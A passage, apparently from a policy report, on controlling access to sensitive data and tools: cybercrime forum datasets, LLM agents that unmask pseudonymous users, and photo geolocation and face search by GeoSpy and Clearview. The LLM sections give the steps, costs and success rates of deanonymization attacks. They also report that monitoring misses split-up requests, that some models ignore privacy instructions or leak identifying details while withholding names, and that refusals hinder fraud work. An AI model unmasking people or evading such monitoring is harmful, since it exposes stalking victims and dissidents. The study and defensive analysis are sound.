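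In his 2020 slides, Clayton compared IMPACT to eBay, where a buyer finds a seller and then agrees terms, and his Centre to Amazon. He also mentioned a project by APWG, an organization that shares phishing data, to write a code of conduct with compulsory monitoring and auditing. The project was unfinished at the time. Audits would address the biggest weakness of Cambridge's approach, but they would cost money, and the Centre already has trouble funding its ordinary work.

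The strictest approach is to keep the data in one room. The Aston Institute for Forensic Linguistics' *Child Sexual Abuse Dark-Web Discussion Forum Corpus* (2021) holds 114,756 posts by 2,074 users of a dark-web forum about child abuse. Aston University, in Birmingham, England, keeps it on a computer with no network connection. Researchers must submit a detailed application, sometimes get permission from an outside organization, and then travel to the university's secure laboratory to work on the posts.

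Under Aston's rule, nobody has to find and delete copies later, as long as visitors leave with none. Staff can also see more easily what a visitor is doing. But the rule would be a poor fit for much of the work Cambridge supports, because researchers in other countries would need time and money to travel, and large experiments would have to run on the laboratory's equipment. Staff would also need to check what visitors took home, since a model trained in the room could contain some of the text.

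The Cambridge Centre refuses to share some data. It monitors traffic on the university's internet connections, which is legal because it works with the staff who protect the network. That defense doesn't cover outsiders, so the Centre releases only narrower datasets extracted from the traffic. Clayton suggested in a 2021 paper that other researchers could propose experiments for the Centre to run on its own systems, which would give them answers without giving them the raw data.

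### What happens after release

The best-known evidence on how researchers treat restrictions comes from computer vision. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited three collections of images of people. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M contained millions of photographs of faces taken from the web, and DukeMTMC contained video of pedestrians on Duke University's campus. Both had drawn public criticism over privacy, and their creators withdrew them in 2019. The third, Labeled Faces in the Wild, remained available.

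Researchers kept using the withdrawn collections, copies of which were still online. Other groups had already built new datasets from the originals, and they continued to distribute these derived datasets under different names after the originals were withdrawn. Peng and colleagues also found that people had trained face-recognition models on data meant for noncommercial research and then released the models under licenses that allowed commercial use. A company could therefore benefit from the photographs without downloading them.

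This is strong evidence that a notice on a website can't recall data that has already been released. It is weaker evidence about Cambridge's contracts, because the image collections were easy to download and no university had to sign for them. The method also detects only uses reported in academic papers, so it would miss a police force or a stalker who used one of the collections.

Similar studies of data released under signed agreements are hard to find. *Data to Infinity and Beyond* (Crowder, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent study of sharing in computer security, looked at 3,840 papers from seven conferences between 2019 and 2023. Of these, 948 presented a new dataset as a main contribution. About 60% of those didn't state whether the data was available to others. Another 287 stated that it was public, and the team could open 265 of those datasets.

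Crowder and colleagues measured how often other researchers used public datasets. They left out data available only on request, so they did not test whether recipients obey conditions. Among 92 public datasets from well-cited papers, 41% had never been reused, and the rest had a median of two reuses. CrimeBB's total of 65 publications seems high by comparison, although it includes papers by the Centre's own staff. At least in this field, a contract and a wait of weeks or months don't seem to deter people who need the data, and publishing a dataset openly doesn't guarantee anyone will use it.

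### What a contract can do

A contract is most effective when the organization that signs it has something to lose. If a licensee leaked CrimeBB, Cambridge could enforce its agreement with the licensee's university, stop sending new data and refuse future requests. Licensees receive new posts automatically, and losing them would hurt because cybercrime research depends on recent material. The licensee's university could also discipline the person responsible. These threats give the university's lawyers and ethics committee a reason to ask questions before they approve a project. We don't know how well the threats deter leaks in practice, as Pankow and colleagues report no case in which the Centre used them.

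All of this depends on someone discovering the breach and on the Centre still being able to reach the licensee. The 74 bounced invitations mean the Centre had no working email address for about one in six of the licensees it tried to contact. Most had probably moved to a new job. Some may still have the files on an old laptop, and their former university may not know. If one of those copies leaked, Cambridge might win damages, but it could not get the data back, and the money would not help the people whose details were in the posts.

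A contract also can't bind a government that hasn't signed it. A security service could order a university in its own country to hand over the database, and local law might forbid the university to tell Cambridge. The Centre has licensees in 31 countries and can't know how every government will behave in ten years, when the files will still be readable. It could refuse applicants from countries it considers too risky, but that would shut out researchers who may have good reasons to study crime there.

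As with VeriDark, a government or a competent programmer could bypass the agreement by collecting posts directly from the forum, if it is still open. The agreement gives more protection to people whose posts have disappeared from the web, since the Centre's archive may hold the only complete collection of them.

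## Identifying pseudonymous users with general-purpose language models

VeriDark's request form and Cambridge's contracts control who gets a specialist collection of posts. But general-purpose language models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, can link accounts without special training on any such collection. They infer facts about the writer from ordinary posts and search for a person who matches.

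Linking accounts used to take either structured data or many hours of skilled work. In the best-known older attack, published in 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous film ratings released by Netflix to profiles on IMDb. Their method compared scores and dates, with extra weight for rarely rated films, so it worked on tables of ratings but not on forum posts.

In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave a version of the Netflix puzzle to general-purpose models that could run code. The models had to pick one customer out of 1,000 from a few ratings with slightly altered scores and dates. Given two ratings, OpenAI's GPT-5 found the right customer 79.2% of the time, compared with 53.3% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 and 56.0% or 60.2% for the 2008 method, depending on how far it let the dates differ. With eight ratings, all of them exceeded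 97%. The models were not always more accurate than the older method, but they needed only a plain-language description of the task, whereas an expert had to design and tune the older method.

### Extract, search, reason, calibrate

Lermen and colleagues built a system that does the same for ordinary writing in four steps. First, a language model reads each person's posts and summarizes what they reveal, such as a job, a city or an unusual hobby. Second, the system turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and shortlists the nearest candidates. Third, a language model reasons about the shortlist and picks the most likely match or nobody. Fourth, the system scores its confidence in each match, and the attacker discards those below a chosen threshold.

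In the main test, the system took 987 profiles from LinkedIn, where people list their careers under their real names, and searched for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The team compared the system with an adapted version of the Netflix method, which used 332 attributes such as employers and programming languages.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
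|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embedding search alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search, then comparison by a language model | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The comparison slightly favors the new system because the Netflix method was not designed for this material. But the gap between the last two rows shows how much the reasoning step improves the results, especially for an attacker who wants few mistakes. The test also resembles what a stalker would do, since he knows his victim's name and wants to find what she writes under a pseudonym.

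In a separate test, the team instead started with accounts and tried to find their owners' names. They gave an agent, a language model that can run its own web searches, a summary of each of 338 Hacker News accounts. The agent correctly identified 226 people (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times, a precision of 90%. At $1 to $4 a profile, each correct identification cost roughly $1.50 to $6. The agent did less well on Reddit, where it identified 13 of 25 academics, with five wrong names, and 9 of 36 people who discussed software careers, with one wrong name. Many of the career posts discussed the trade only in general terms.

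### Testing without exposing anyone

A researcher who unmasks an anonymous person may do harm and usually can't confirm the answer. Lermen and colleagues therefore tested their attack on Hacker News members who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They used a language model to remove names, links and other directly identifying details, then tried to match each member to the right LinkedIn profile. In another test, they split individual Reddit users' comments into an earlier and a later profile, at least a year apart, and tried to match the two.

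Both kinds of profile are probably easier to match than a real pseudonymous account. People who advertise their LinkedIn page have little reason to be careful about what else they reveal, and two halves of one account have more in common than two accounts that someone deliberately keeps separate. Lermen and colleagues accept that their measured recall may therefore be too high, but they argue that the attack should make no more wrong guesses on ordinary profiles than on theirs.

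Even if that is true, precision could fall. If the agent again misidentified 25 of 338 careful users but correctly identified only 50, its precision would be 67% instead of 90%.

People who write more are much easier to find. In a test on 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films in more than one community, the system recovered 8.5% of matches at 90% precision. The rate was 3.1% for users who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

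### Pool size and missing matches

A larger pool of candidates makes the task harder, but only slowly. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision was 68.3% with 1,000 candidates and 55.2% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues fitted a line to these results:

recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(number of candidates).

Each tenfold increase in the pool of candidates lowers recall by about nine percentage points. Extrapolating this trend gives a recall of 45% among a million candidates and 27% among 100 million, although nobody has tested the system on pools that large.

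In most of the tests, every target had a match in the pool. A real target may have no second account at all. Let *b* be the share of targets that do have a match and *r* the recall. Let *w* be the share of those targets for whom the system picks the wrong person, and *f* the share of targets without a match for whom it names anybody. Then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *wb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

To estimate *f*, the team added 5,000 Reddit profiles with no match. They concluded that the system could still find at least 9% of matches at 90% precision when only one target in 10,000 has a match.

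That estimate is shaky because it depends on an error rate too low to measure with 5,000 test profiles. In 10,000 searches, a 9% chance of finding the single match gives 0.09 correct identifications on average. A precision of 90% then allows only 0.01 wrong ones, or about one error per million targets. The estimate must come from a threshold at which none of the 5,000 profiles produced a false match, which is compatible with a true error rate as high as about 0.06%. At that rate, 10,000 searches would produce about six false matches, and precision would be about 1.5%. Lermen and colleagues note that the results vary widely when matches are rare. The evidence is much stronger for cases where the attacker has good reason to think that the target is in the pool.

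### Interviews with the names removed

On December 4, 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they use AI, after removing some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists and found 24 that mentioned published work. An agent searched for publications that matched the descriptions and, in Li's judgment, found the right ones for six interviews. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. A match to a paper with several authors only narrows down who the interviewee could be, but some of the matches were theses, which have one author.

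Lermen and colleagues later ran their own agent on 33 of the scientists. It named 11, and the team judged nine of the names correct. Neither study could check its answers against the participants' real names.

Some of the scientists had criticized colleagues or described uses of AI that might break their employers' rules. Li wrote to Anthropic the day after the release and suggested that it take the data down, at least temporarily, and ask participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of the raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It made the consent clearer on the dataset's page but had taken no further action by January 8, 2026. The script for the general workforce interviews, however, included the assurance that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you".

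*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. This rate is far below the 25% that Li found among scientists who discussed publications, and is a better guide to the risk for an ordinary participant. Wen and Li still lacked the participants' real names, so they also wrote 822 artificial interviews using public facts about real people who had answered questions on Reddit and linked to pages about themselves.

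Wen and Li tested 15 combinations of models and settings on these interviews. The best five identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the people. Two of the five used Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, open-weight models that anyone can download and run. Three open-weight models could name 15–28% of the people without searching the web. Keeping only the answers that the models marked as high-confidence raised precision in the six strongest setups from 18–45% to 89–97%. These people had unusually large public footprints, so the results don't show how often the models would identify a random internet user.

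### Why bulk text still matters

These systems rely mainly on what people write about. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, tested on news articles an agent that also measures style, such as sentence length, punctuation and variety of words. The agent used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Given 500 earlier articles by one journalist, it could tell that journalist's work from other people's with an F1 score of 0.827. When it had to choose among ten suspects, the score fell to 0.363.

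The agent did much worse without a list of suspects. Its first guess was right for 7.8% of articles, and the true author was among its top three for 15.6%. It also needed a database of journalists and their work to get these results. When it had to find candidates through web search instead, it never identified anyone correctly, and its list of 20 included the true author only 1.2% of the time, compared with 78.1% with the database. A newer model would probably search better, but the size of the gap suggests that a large, organized collection of text is still an advantage.

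Restrictions on specialist training data now give less protection, but an attacker still needs text to search. Lermen and colleagues needed profiles of 89,000 Hacker News users for one test and used public copies of Reddit's comments for another. A rule that stops people from copying a whole forum can therefore still slow an attacker down.

### Who gains from the lower price

A security ministry could run the agent on 10,000 anonymous critics for $10,000 to $40,000. If the Hacker News results carried over, the agent would identify about 6,700 of them correctly and 740 incorrectly. Real critics would probably be harder to identify, but a government willing to question innocent people may not care much about the errors.

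These models could also help a small police force with no specialist unit check whether an extortionist has written elsewhere under another name. The force could get a lead in minutes and confirm it by other means. But in many countries, the police can already get a court order for a platform's account records, so the models would help them most when the platform is abroad, keeps no records or refuses to cooperate. Dissidents often choose foreign platforms for those reasons, so the models would help a security ministry in the same situations. A stalker, who could never get a court order, may gain the most compared with what he could do before.

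The method also works better on people who reveal personal details than on people who withhold them. A woman who asks a support forum how to leave a violent husband may have to mention her children, her job and the kind of town she lives in, while a professional extortionist has good reason to leave such details out. None of these studies tested the models on criminals' accounts, so nobody knows how much the method would help detectives.

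### Publishing the method but not the code

Lermen and colleagues published their results and the general design but withheld the code and processed data. They argue that any moderately skilled attacker could do the same with models sold to the public, so publishing would add little risk and would warn users and platforms while the attack still takes some effort. In a post about the study, they acknowledged that publication might speed up misuse. Li made a similar argument and also withheld the detailed prompts.

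The later results support the claim that secrecy would not have protected people for long, since Wen and Li used widely available models and an ordinary search service. This also weakens the case for withholding code, which would stop few people who can program. Withholding it does keep a finished tool away from people who can't program, such as most stalkers, although they can also ask a chatbot.

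The case for withholding the data is stronger. The processed files would list real people matched to their accounts, including people who might later delete the link between the two. But without the data, outsiders can't rerun the tests, including the doubtful one on rare matches. Wen and Li also withheld their interviews and answers, but they are designing a service that would let researchers run evaluations under controlled access. Clayton proposed something similar for the Cambridge Centre's network traffic.

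It is less clear how much good the warnings have done. Li's warning led to a clearer notice about consent, but the interviews stayed online. Users who read about the studies can at least be more careful. Publication still seems justified, because the people at risk had no other way to learn that a pseudonym now protects them less.

### Limits on data, refusals and monitoring

Lermen and colleagues think restricting access to data is the most effective short-term measure. Platforms could limit how quickly a program can request users' posts, detect automated copying and restrict bulk exports. These measures would make large searches more expensive, but they would do little to protect someone whose posts are already in a public archive or to stop a stalker who needs to read only one account.

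Model providers could train their models to refuse requests to unmask people, and could monitor use for signs of unmasking, but Lermen and colleagues doubt that either would work well. Companies summarize people's posts, compute embeddings and rank candidates every day for harmless reasons such as recruitment or product recommendations. A provider that sees only one of these steps may be unable to tell whether it is part of an attempt to unmask someone. Zhang and Zhang found that models usually refused only when explicitly asked to unmask an author.

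Refusals that hinder stalkers can also hinder legitimate work such as fraud investigation. Ko and colleagues gave models two small tables of records with one person in common, then asked an ordinary business question. Claude 4.5 linked the two records in 77% of cases without being asked, and GPT-5 did so in 13%. An instruction to protect privacy cut these rates to 7% and zero. But in tests that asked the model to find a particular person, such as a customer suspected of posting fake reviews, the instruction also lowered Claude's score for completing the task from 0.99 to 0.45, while GPT-5's fell only from 0.87 to 0.82.

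Wen and Li tested a similar instruction on 143 artificial interviews that at least one model had already identified. Average accuracy fell from 75.1% to 21.6%. Two models stopped naming anyone, while Llama 4 Maverick did not follow the instruction and its accuracy rose slightly. In 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, its searches had already found it. In 58% of them, the answer still described the person in detail, sometimes including an employer and a research field. A provider that checks only for names in the final answer would miss many of these cases.

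Removing clues from the text before release has limits too. When Wen and Li masked names, places and organizations in the 143 interviews, at least one model still identified 85.3% of the people. Replacing true details with plausible false ones cut average accuracy by more than half, to 34.2%, but would also make the interviews less useful for research. Rewriting worked better against Zhang and Zhang's style-based agent. After a model rewrote articles to remove the features that had revealed the author, the agent ranked the true author in its top three for 1.2% of articles, down from 15.6%. Zhang and Zhang did not test an attacker who knew about the rewriting and adapted to it.

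Monitoring itself reduces customers' privacy, because the provider has to examine what they type. Some services pass on users' prompts anonymously to avoid this. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) examined whether a provider could still identify who wrote the prompts, and found that tools for rewriting them made almost no difference to its success.

### What the providers' rules cover

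Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits customers from identifying or locating people from anonymous or pseudonymous activity "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm". The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. Like VeriDark's rule on dissidents, this prohibition depends on the user's purpose, which the user may misrepresent. A woman may ask Claude to help her find out whether her former husband is behind a threatening account, but he may also claim to be the victim when he asks Claude to identify an account of hers.

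Other, broader parts of the policy bar customers from tracking a person's online activity without consent, including for monitoring in police investigations. A detective who wanted to follow a drug vendor across accounts would therefore probably need special terms, which Anthropic may agree to with some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. The policy exempts journalism and authorized security research as long as they don't serve a prohibited purpose. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* also forbids using agents to compile profiles based on people's sensitive characteristics or personal circumstances. Such profiling is close to the extraction step in Lermen and colleagues' system, whatever the user's purpose.

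OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid customers to collect or profile people's private or sensitive information without authorization, but have no separate rule on pseudonymous accounts. Police and intelligence agencies need OpenAI's approval to use its services for their work, and OpenAI can grant exceptions for particular partners and uses. The policies also ban "unsolicited safety testing", which could include some studies of deanonymization if read broadly, although another clause permits model evaluation and benchmarking. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* bars content that tracks or monitors people without their consent.

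Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all look for violations, and Google uses both automated systems and human review. Anthropic and OpenAI can cut off customers who break the rules. It is hard to find published figures on how often any of the three has cut off a customer for unmasking someone. The approval rules for police let the companies ask an agency about its legal powers and oversight before it starts. For other users, the provider has to infer the purpose from the conversation.

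Providers can monitor and close accounts, but a person or ministry with enough hardware can download a model and run it without one. Two downloadable models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, did about as well as the best proprietary models in Wen and Li's test.

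## GeoSpy and Clearview AI: photo search restricted to police

GeoSpy estimates where a photograph was taken, and Clearview AI finds other photographs on the web of the person in it. Both had private users at first and now sell mainly to police. Each company runs the searches on its own servers, so it can refuse a customer or close an account. But a refusal protects people only if the rejected customer can't get similar results elsewhere.

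### How GeoSpy locates a photograph

GeoSpy, made by Graylark Technologies of Boston, combines estimation with matching. Estimation does not need an earlier picture of the place. Engineers train a model on geotagged images from around the world to associate architecture, plants and soil with particular regions. GeoSpy (2025) put the accuracy of estimation at 1 to 25 kilometers, which is often enough to tell an investigator which city to search.

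Matching compares the photograph with street images of a city the company has already covered. The software turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers like those that Lermen and colleagues computed from people's posts. It then finds the reference image with the closest numbers and uses that image's coordinates as the location, which is sometimes accurate to within a meter, according to the company. GeoSpy's *Superbolt* (2024) describes a model trained on 46 million street-level images to recognize a building from a new angle, in different light or after repainting. A single city may need millions of reference images, and matching fails wherever the company has none. Bee Maps, which supplies street imagery, lists its own data, Flickr and Mapillary among Graylark's sources.

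### From a Reddit post to police contracts

Dan Heinen, then an AI research engineer at a defense company, built GeoSpy as a side project with his twin brothers and shared it on Reddit in about 2023, according to Silverman (2025) in *AI-enabled geolocation*. Members of the public used it for months, and some asked in the chat group of his company, Graylark, for help stalking particular women. 404 Media's *The Powerful AI Tool That Cops (or Stalkers) Can Use* reported that Heinen aggressively rebuffed them. He kept the tool open to the public, however, until the news site asked him for comment in January 2025, and Graylark closed public access a day later.

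Closing public access to GeoSpy took only a limited capability away from stalkers. The free version could usually identify a city or an area but not a street, according to heise's *Graylark closes public access to AI tool for geolocation*, and Graylark reserved matching for its paid product.

In emails from October 2024, published in *LAPD Eyes 'GeoSpy', an AI Tool That Can Geolocate Photos in Seconds* (Cox, 2025), an official in the Los Angeles police's Robbery-Homicide division asked for one GeoSpy license. Heinen quoted $5,000 a year for 350 searches, or about $14 each. In February 2026, 404 Media's *Cops Are Buying 'GeoSpy', an AI That Geolocates Photos in Seconds* confirmed that the Los Angeles police and the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office had bought access.

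Selling only to police doesn't determine what they may use the product for. In August 2025, Heinen posted a demonstration that located a house using doorbell-camera footage from a social media post, which blamed a killing on illegal immigrants and "sanctuary" cities. These cities, including Los Angeles, limit their police's cooperation with immigration enforcement. In an interview the same week, he said it was "not my job to play the ethics game" because elected officials would eventually work out the rules. Each police force has to write its own rules until then.

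### What police have gained from GeoSpy

GeoSpy's own *Catching a Fugitive in 20 Minutes* (2025) describes the most striking success. A man wanted on drug and firearms charges posted a picture of a car on Instagram. The software reportedly returned a street address within seconds, and officers arrested him within 20 minutes. He was in a new development that neither Street View nor recent satellite images covered. Matching can't find a place that is missing from the database, so Graylark must have had recent images of its own. Outsiders can't check the story because the company did not name the police force.

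One named customer, the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office, has been much less enthusiastic. In an early email, the office called its tests promising, but a spokesman later said the tool had "not resulted in any significant investigative breakthroughs or arrests" and that staff had reviewed it in only a small number of cases. His statement appears in Bot Mutiny's *Raven (GeoSpy) Pitches Police on Interior Photo Geolocation* (2026), which summarizes 404 Media's reporting. So few cases can't show that the product doesn't work, but they don't support the company's larger claims either.

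There is little independent evidence of GeoSpy's accuracy. Cooper Quintin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, tried the tool and told Cox that it was "not very accurate" in his experience and could lead to false accusations. *AI powered geolocation tool faces backlash over stalking risks*, an unsigned summary of 404 Media's own tests, reports that GeoSpy located a Mexico City protest to within a few blocks but misplaced a photo of the Los Angeles fires. GeoSeer (2026), a competitor that sells a similar service to the public, found no credible independent comparison with GeoSpy's current version. It blamed the lack of public access, a restriction that keeps out independent testers as well as stalkers.

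Graylark has since renamed the product Raven and extended it to photos of rooms. Cox (2026) reported in *AI Company Lets Cops Pinpoint Specific Houses* that it was clearly drawing on property sites such as Zillow and Airbnb. In two demonstrations, it traced a photo of a washer and dryer to a short-term rental in Charlotte, North Carolina, and a photo of a bathroom to a beach house in California. The software looks for distinctive features that recur in other pictures of the same property, so the photos need not be identical. TechSpot's *Police are using AI to locate homes from a single interior photo* (2026) pointed out that it can only find a home if it has other pictures of it.

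Heinen presents this as a tool for trafficking cases, in which investigators may have a photograph of a victim in an unknown room. If it works, the benefit is serious, because the room may be the only clue. A selfie from a woman's new apartment contains the same kind of clue. Heinen discovered the ability when he uploaded a picture of his girlfriend in a bathroom and the software put a pin on San Francisco. Airbnb replied that it removes location data from listing photos and gives a guest the address only after a booking. Airbnb and Zillow both said that they forbid scraping, the automated copying of their pages. Neither site can protect a former tenant whose apartment still appears in an old advertisement.

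### How Clearview searches for a face

Clearview AI copies photographs from public web pages, including social media. Its software finds each face, and a neural network turns the face into a vector, a list of numbers in which no single number represents the nose or the eyes. Engineers train such a network on many photographs of the same people, adjusting it until two pictures of one person produce vectors that point in nearly the same direction.

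A common way to compare two faces, *a* and *b*, is cosine similarity:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|).

The numerator multiplies the numbers in the same position in the two lists and adds the results, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. The vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) both have length 1, and their similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, so the photographs probably show the same person. The similarity of (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) is zero. A search compares the suspect's vector with those in the database and returns the closest photographs with links to the pages they came from, where an officer may find a name.

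Clearview had about 3 billion images in January 2020, when Kashmir Hill of *The New York Times* brought the company to wide attention, and it has since claimed more than 50 billion. A larger collection is more likely to contain the suspect but, as with author matching, it also produces more false matches. At a hypothetical error rate of one image in a billion, a search of 50 billion images would return about 50 wrong pictures.

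### The 2022 settlement

Clearview's early users included private individuals and businesses as well as police. Hill reported that investors and their friends had used the app privately, and that one billionaire had photographed his daughter's date in a restaurant to find out who he was. A client list that BuzzFeed News obtained in February 2020 included retailers and banks. In May 2020, Clearview said it would stop serving private businesses.

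The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and groups representing abuse survivors, sex workers and immigrants sued in Illinois the same month. Illinois has an unusually strict law that requires private companies to get consent before they collect a person's faceprint. The parties settled in May 2022 without an admission of wrongdoing by Clearview, on these main terms:

| Who or what | Limit |
|---|---|
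| Most private companies and individuals, anywhere in the United States | Permanent ban on access to the face database |
| Customers in Illinois, including state and local police | No access for five years |
| Individual police officers | No free trials without their employer's knowledge or approval |
| Illinois residents | A form to block their faces from search results, and an attempt to filter out photos from the state for five years |

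The private ban has exceptions that follow the Illinois law, including some for financial institutions and government contractors. It also covers only the database, so Clearview may sell its matching software to a business that supplies its own photographs. Federal agencies and police in other states could continue as before, and the five-year limit on Illinois police ends in 2027. Clearview's lawyer, Floyd Abrams, said that the settlement required no "material change in the company's business model". The company had already announced that it was leaving the private market, which supports his claim. The settlement made that decision binding, so Clearview can't easily reverse it under new owners or when it needs money, whereas no comparable court order enforces GeoSpy's restriction.

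The settlement limits who can be a customer but not which crimes customers investigate. In September 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement signed a contract that covered investigations of child exploitation and assaults on law-enforcement officers. Identifying someone who attacks an officer is ordinary police work, but at a demonstration it may involve searching the faces of people who only attended.

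### Europe's fines and ban

European regulators object to Clearview's database regardless of who uses it. Authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined the company €20 million in 2022 for processing people's faces without a legal basis. The Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024 and warned that Dutch organizations that used the service could also be fined. Sweden fined its own police in 2021 after officers used Clearview without authorization.

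Clearview called the Dutch decision unlawful and unenforceable, and argued that EU data-protection law does not apply to it because it has no offices or customers in the European Union. The privacy group noyb, which filed a criminal complaint in Austria in October 2025, said the company had ignored the fines. In Britain, a tribunal overturned a £7.5 million fine in 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign governments. A higher tribunal sided with the regulator in October 2025 and sent the case back.

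Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that build face databases through untargeted scraping of the web or security-camera footage. This makes it hard for Clearview to sell lawfully to European police again. But the ban has not removed Europeans' photographs from Clearview's database in the United States, which American officers can still search.

### Solved cases and wrongful arrests

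Clearview has helped police identify men whom a search of mugshots might never have found. Hill's first article described a shooting in a park, filmed by a bystander, that Indiana police solved within 20 minutes. The gunman had no driver's license or adult arrest record, so his face was not in government databases, but Clearview found him in a social media video with his name in the caption. In a 2019 child-abuse case, a federal agent had only images of the abuse to identify the man in them. A search found him in the background of someone else's photograph from a trade show in Las Vegas. The agent traced him from there, and a court later sentenced him to 35 years in prison.

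Restricting Clearview to police would have harmed Andrew Conlyn, a Florida man whom prosecutors charged with killing a friend in a car crash. He said he had been the passenger and a stranger had pulled him from the wreck. Police had filmed the stranger but not recorded his name. Clearview let Conlyn's defense lawyer use its service to search for the man, and the search identified him almost at once. Prosecutors dropped the charge. The company then offered the service to public defenders, though their offices rarely have as much money as a police force.

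A mistaken face match led police in Georgia to arrest Randal Quran Reid in November 2022 for thefts of designer handbags in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. The Louisiana sheriff's office that relied on the match had a contract with Clearview. Its warrant application attributed the identification to a "credible source" and did not mention the software. Reid spent six days in jail before the office withdrew the warrant.

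*The Washington Post* counted at least eight wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in the United States by January 2025, several of them involving other companies' software. It also found that 15 police departments had arrested people after a match without other evidence tying them to the crime. Hoan Ton-That, then Clearview's chief executive, attributed such arrests to "poor policing". He was partly right, because the company tells officers to treat a match as a lead. But the software also makes mistaken identification by witnesses more likely, because an innocent person it finds among billions of images will look very much like the offender. A witness who picks that person from a set of photographs therefore adds little independent evidence, and officers need other evidence, such as phone records or proof that the person was in the state.

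In 2023, Ton-That told the BBC that US police had run nearly a million Clearview searches, and Miami's police said they used the tool about 450 times a year and that it had helped solve several murders. These figures suggest substantial benefits, but nobody has published a count of correct and incorrect leads, so we can't tell how often a lead is correct.

### Locating photos with a chatbot

In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that its new models could work out where they had taken their photographs. In a reply quoted in PetaPixel's *When AI Can Geolocate a Photo* (2025), OpenAI mentioned benefits for accessibility, research and emergency response, and said it had trained the models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information. In a test described in EPIC's *Dear Chatbots, Don’t Fuel Data Broker-Driven Doxxing*, four leading chatbots refused, at least at first, to provide someone's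 home address. But a request to locate a photograph needn't mention a person or an address, and may come from someone sorting old holiday pictures.

The investigative group Bellingcat tested 24 models in August 2025 on its researchers' own travel photos. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reported that Google's AI Mode did best and was the only one to identify the Dutch town of Noordwijk from a beach, a hotel and a Ferris wheel. OpenAI's GPT-5 placed the same beach in France and did worse overall than an earlier model that the company had just withdrawn. Most of the models gave at least one false answer. The test used only 20 photos, but it shows that a substitute for GeoSpy can suddenly get worse when a provider changes its models.

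Larger tests have measured how often general-purpose models place a photo within one kilometer of where it was taken. Zhang and Cheng (2025), in *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models*, used street-level images. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Where You Think*, chose 525 ordinary outdoor photos from six world regions and removed famous landmarks and anything that directly revealed the location. They had the models list visual clues before narrowing down the place, and assumed that an attacker could also search the web. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) used 6,000 photos from Flickr and gave its models no search tools.

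| Test | Model | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Cheng, street images | Best model tested | 49% |
| Shi and colleagues, ordinary photos | Gemini-3-Flash | 25.7% |
| Shi and colleagues, ordinary photos | GPT-5-mini | 17.0% |
| Anthropic, Flickr photos | Claude Mythos Preview | 23.7% |
| Anthropic, Flickr photos | Claude Opus 5 | 18.0% |
| Anthropic, Flickr photos | Kimi K3 (downloadable) | 16.7% |

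Street images are probably easier because they show roads, poles and buildings that differ from country to country. The other two tests are closer to what a stalker would find on a victim's social media page. They show that a general model usually fails to find the neighborhood but succeeds often enough to be dangerous. Half of Mythos Preview's guesses were within 37 kilometers of the true location. In a separate study of online play, top players of GeoGuessr, a game of guessing locations from Street View, had a median error of 151 kilometers, though they saw different images and could look around the scene.

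In Shi and colleagues' test, Gemini-3-Flash cost about 17 cents a photo, while a GeoSpy search cost about $14 at the 2024 price. Ten photos would cost $1.73. If each guess had an independent 25.7% chance of falling within a kilometer, the chance that at least one did would be 95%. The real chance would be lower because photos from one neighborhood tend to share clues, and the stalker wouldn't know which guess to trust unless several agreed. But he may know his former partner well enough to rule out the wrong ones.

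A circle with a radius of one kilometer can still contain tens of thousands of people. Heinen has compared using a language model for this work to using a chainsaw for surgery, a fair comparison when the task is to find a building. GeoSpy's reference database can narrow a location from a neighborhood to an address, and restricting the tool to police keeps that last step from other people who would buy it. However, a patient stalker could find the address by hand, by comparing the victim's picture with Street View along a few dozen streets.

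Police can also use the cheaper models, but they should be careful with the models' explanations. Georgia Tech (2026) reported that the best model in its researchers' test reached 90% accuracy, close to the 96% of expert human players. It did not say how close a guess had to be to count as correct. The experts checked the models' reasons and found some invented details. James Hays, one of the researchers, thinks the models recognize a place first and then look for evidence to support the answer. A convincing list of clues may therefore give a detective no better grounds for a search warrant than the guess alone.

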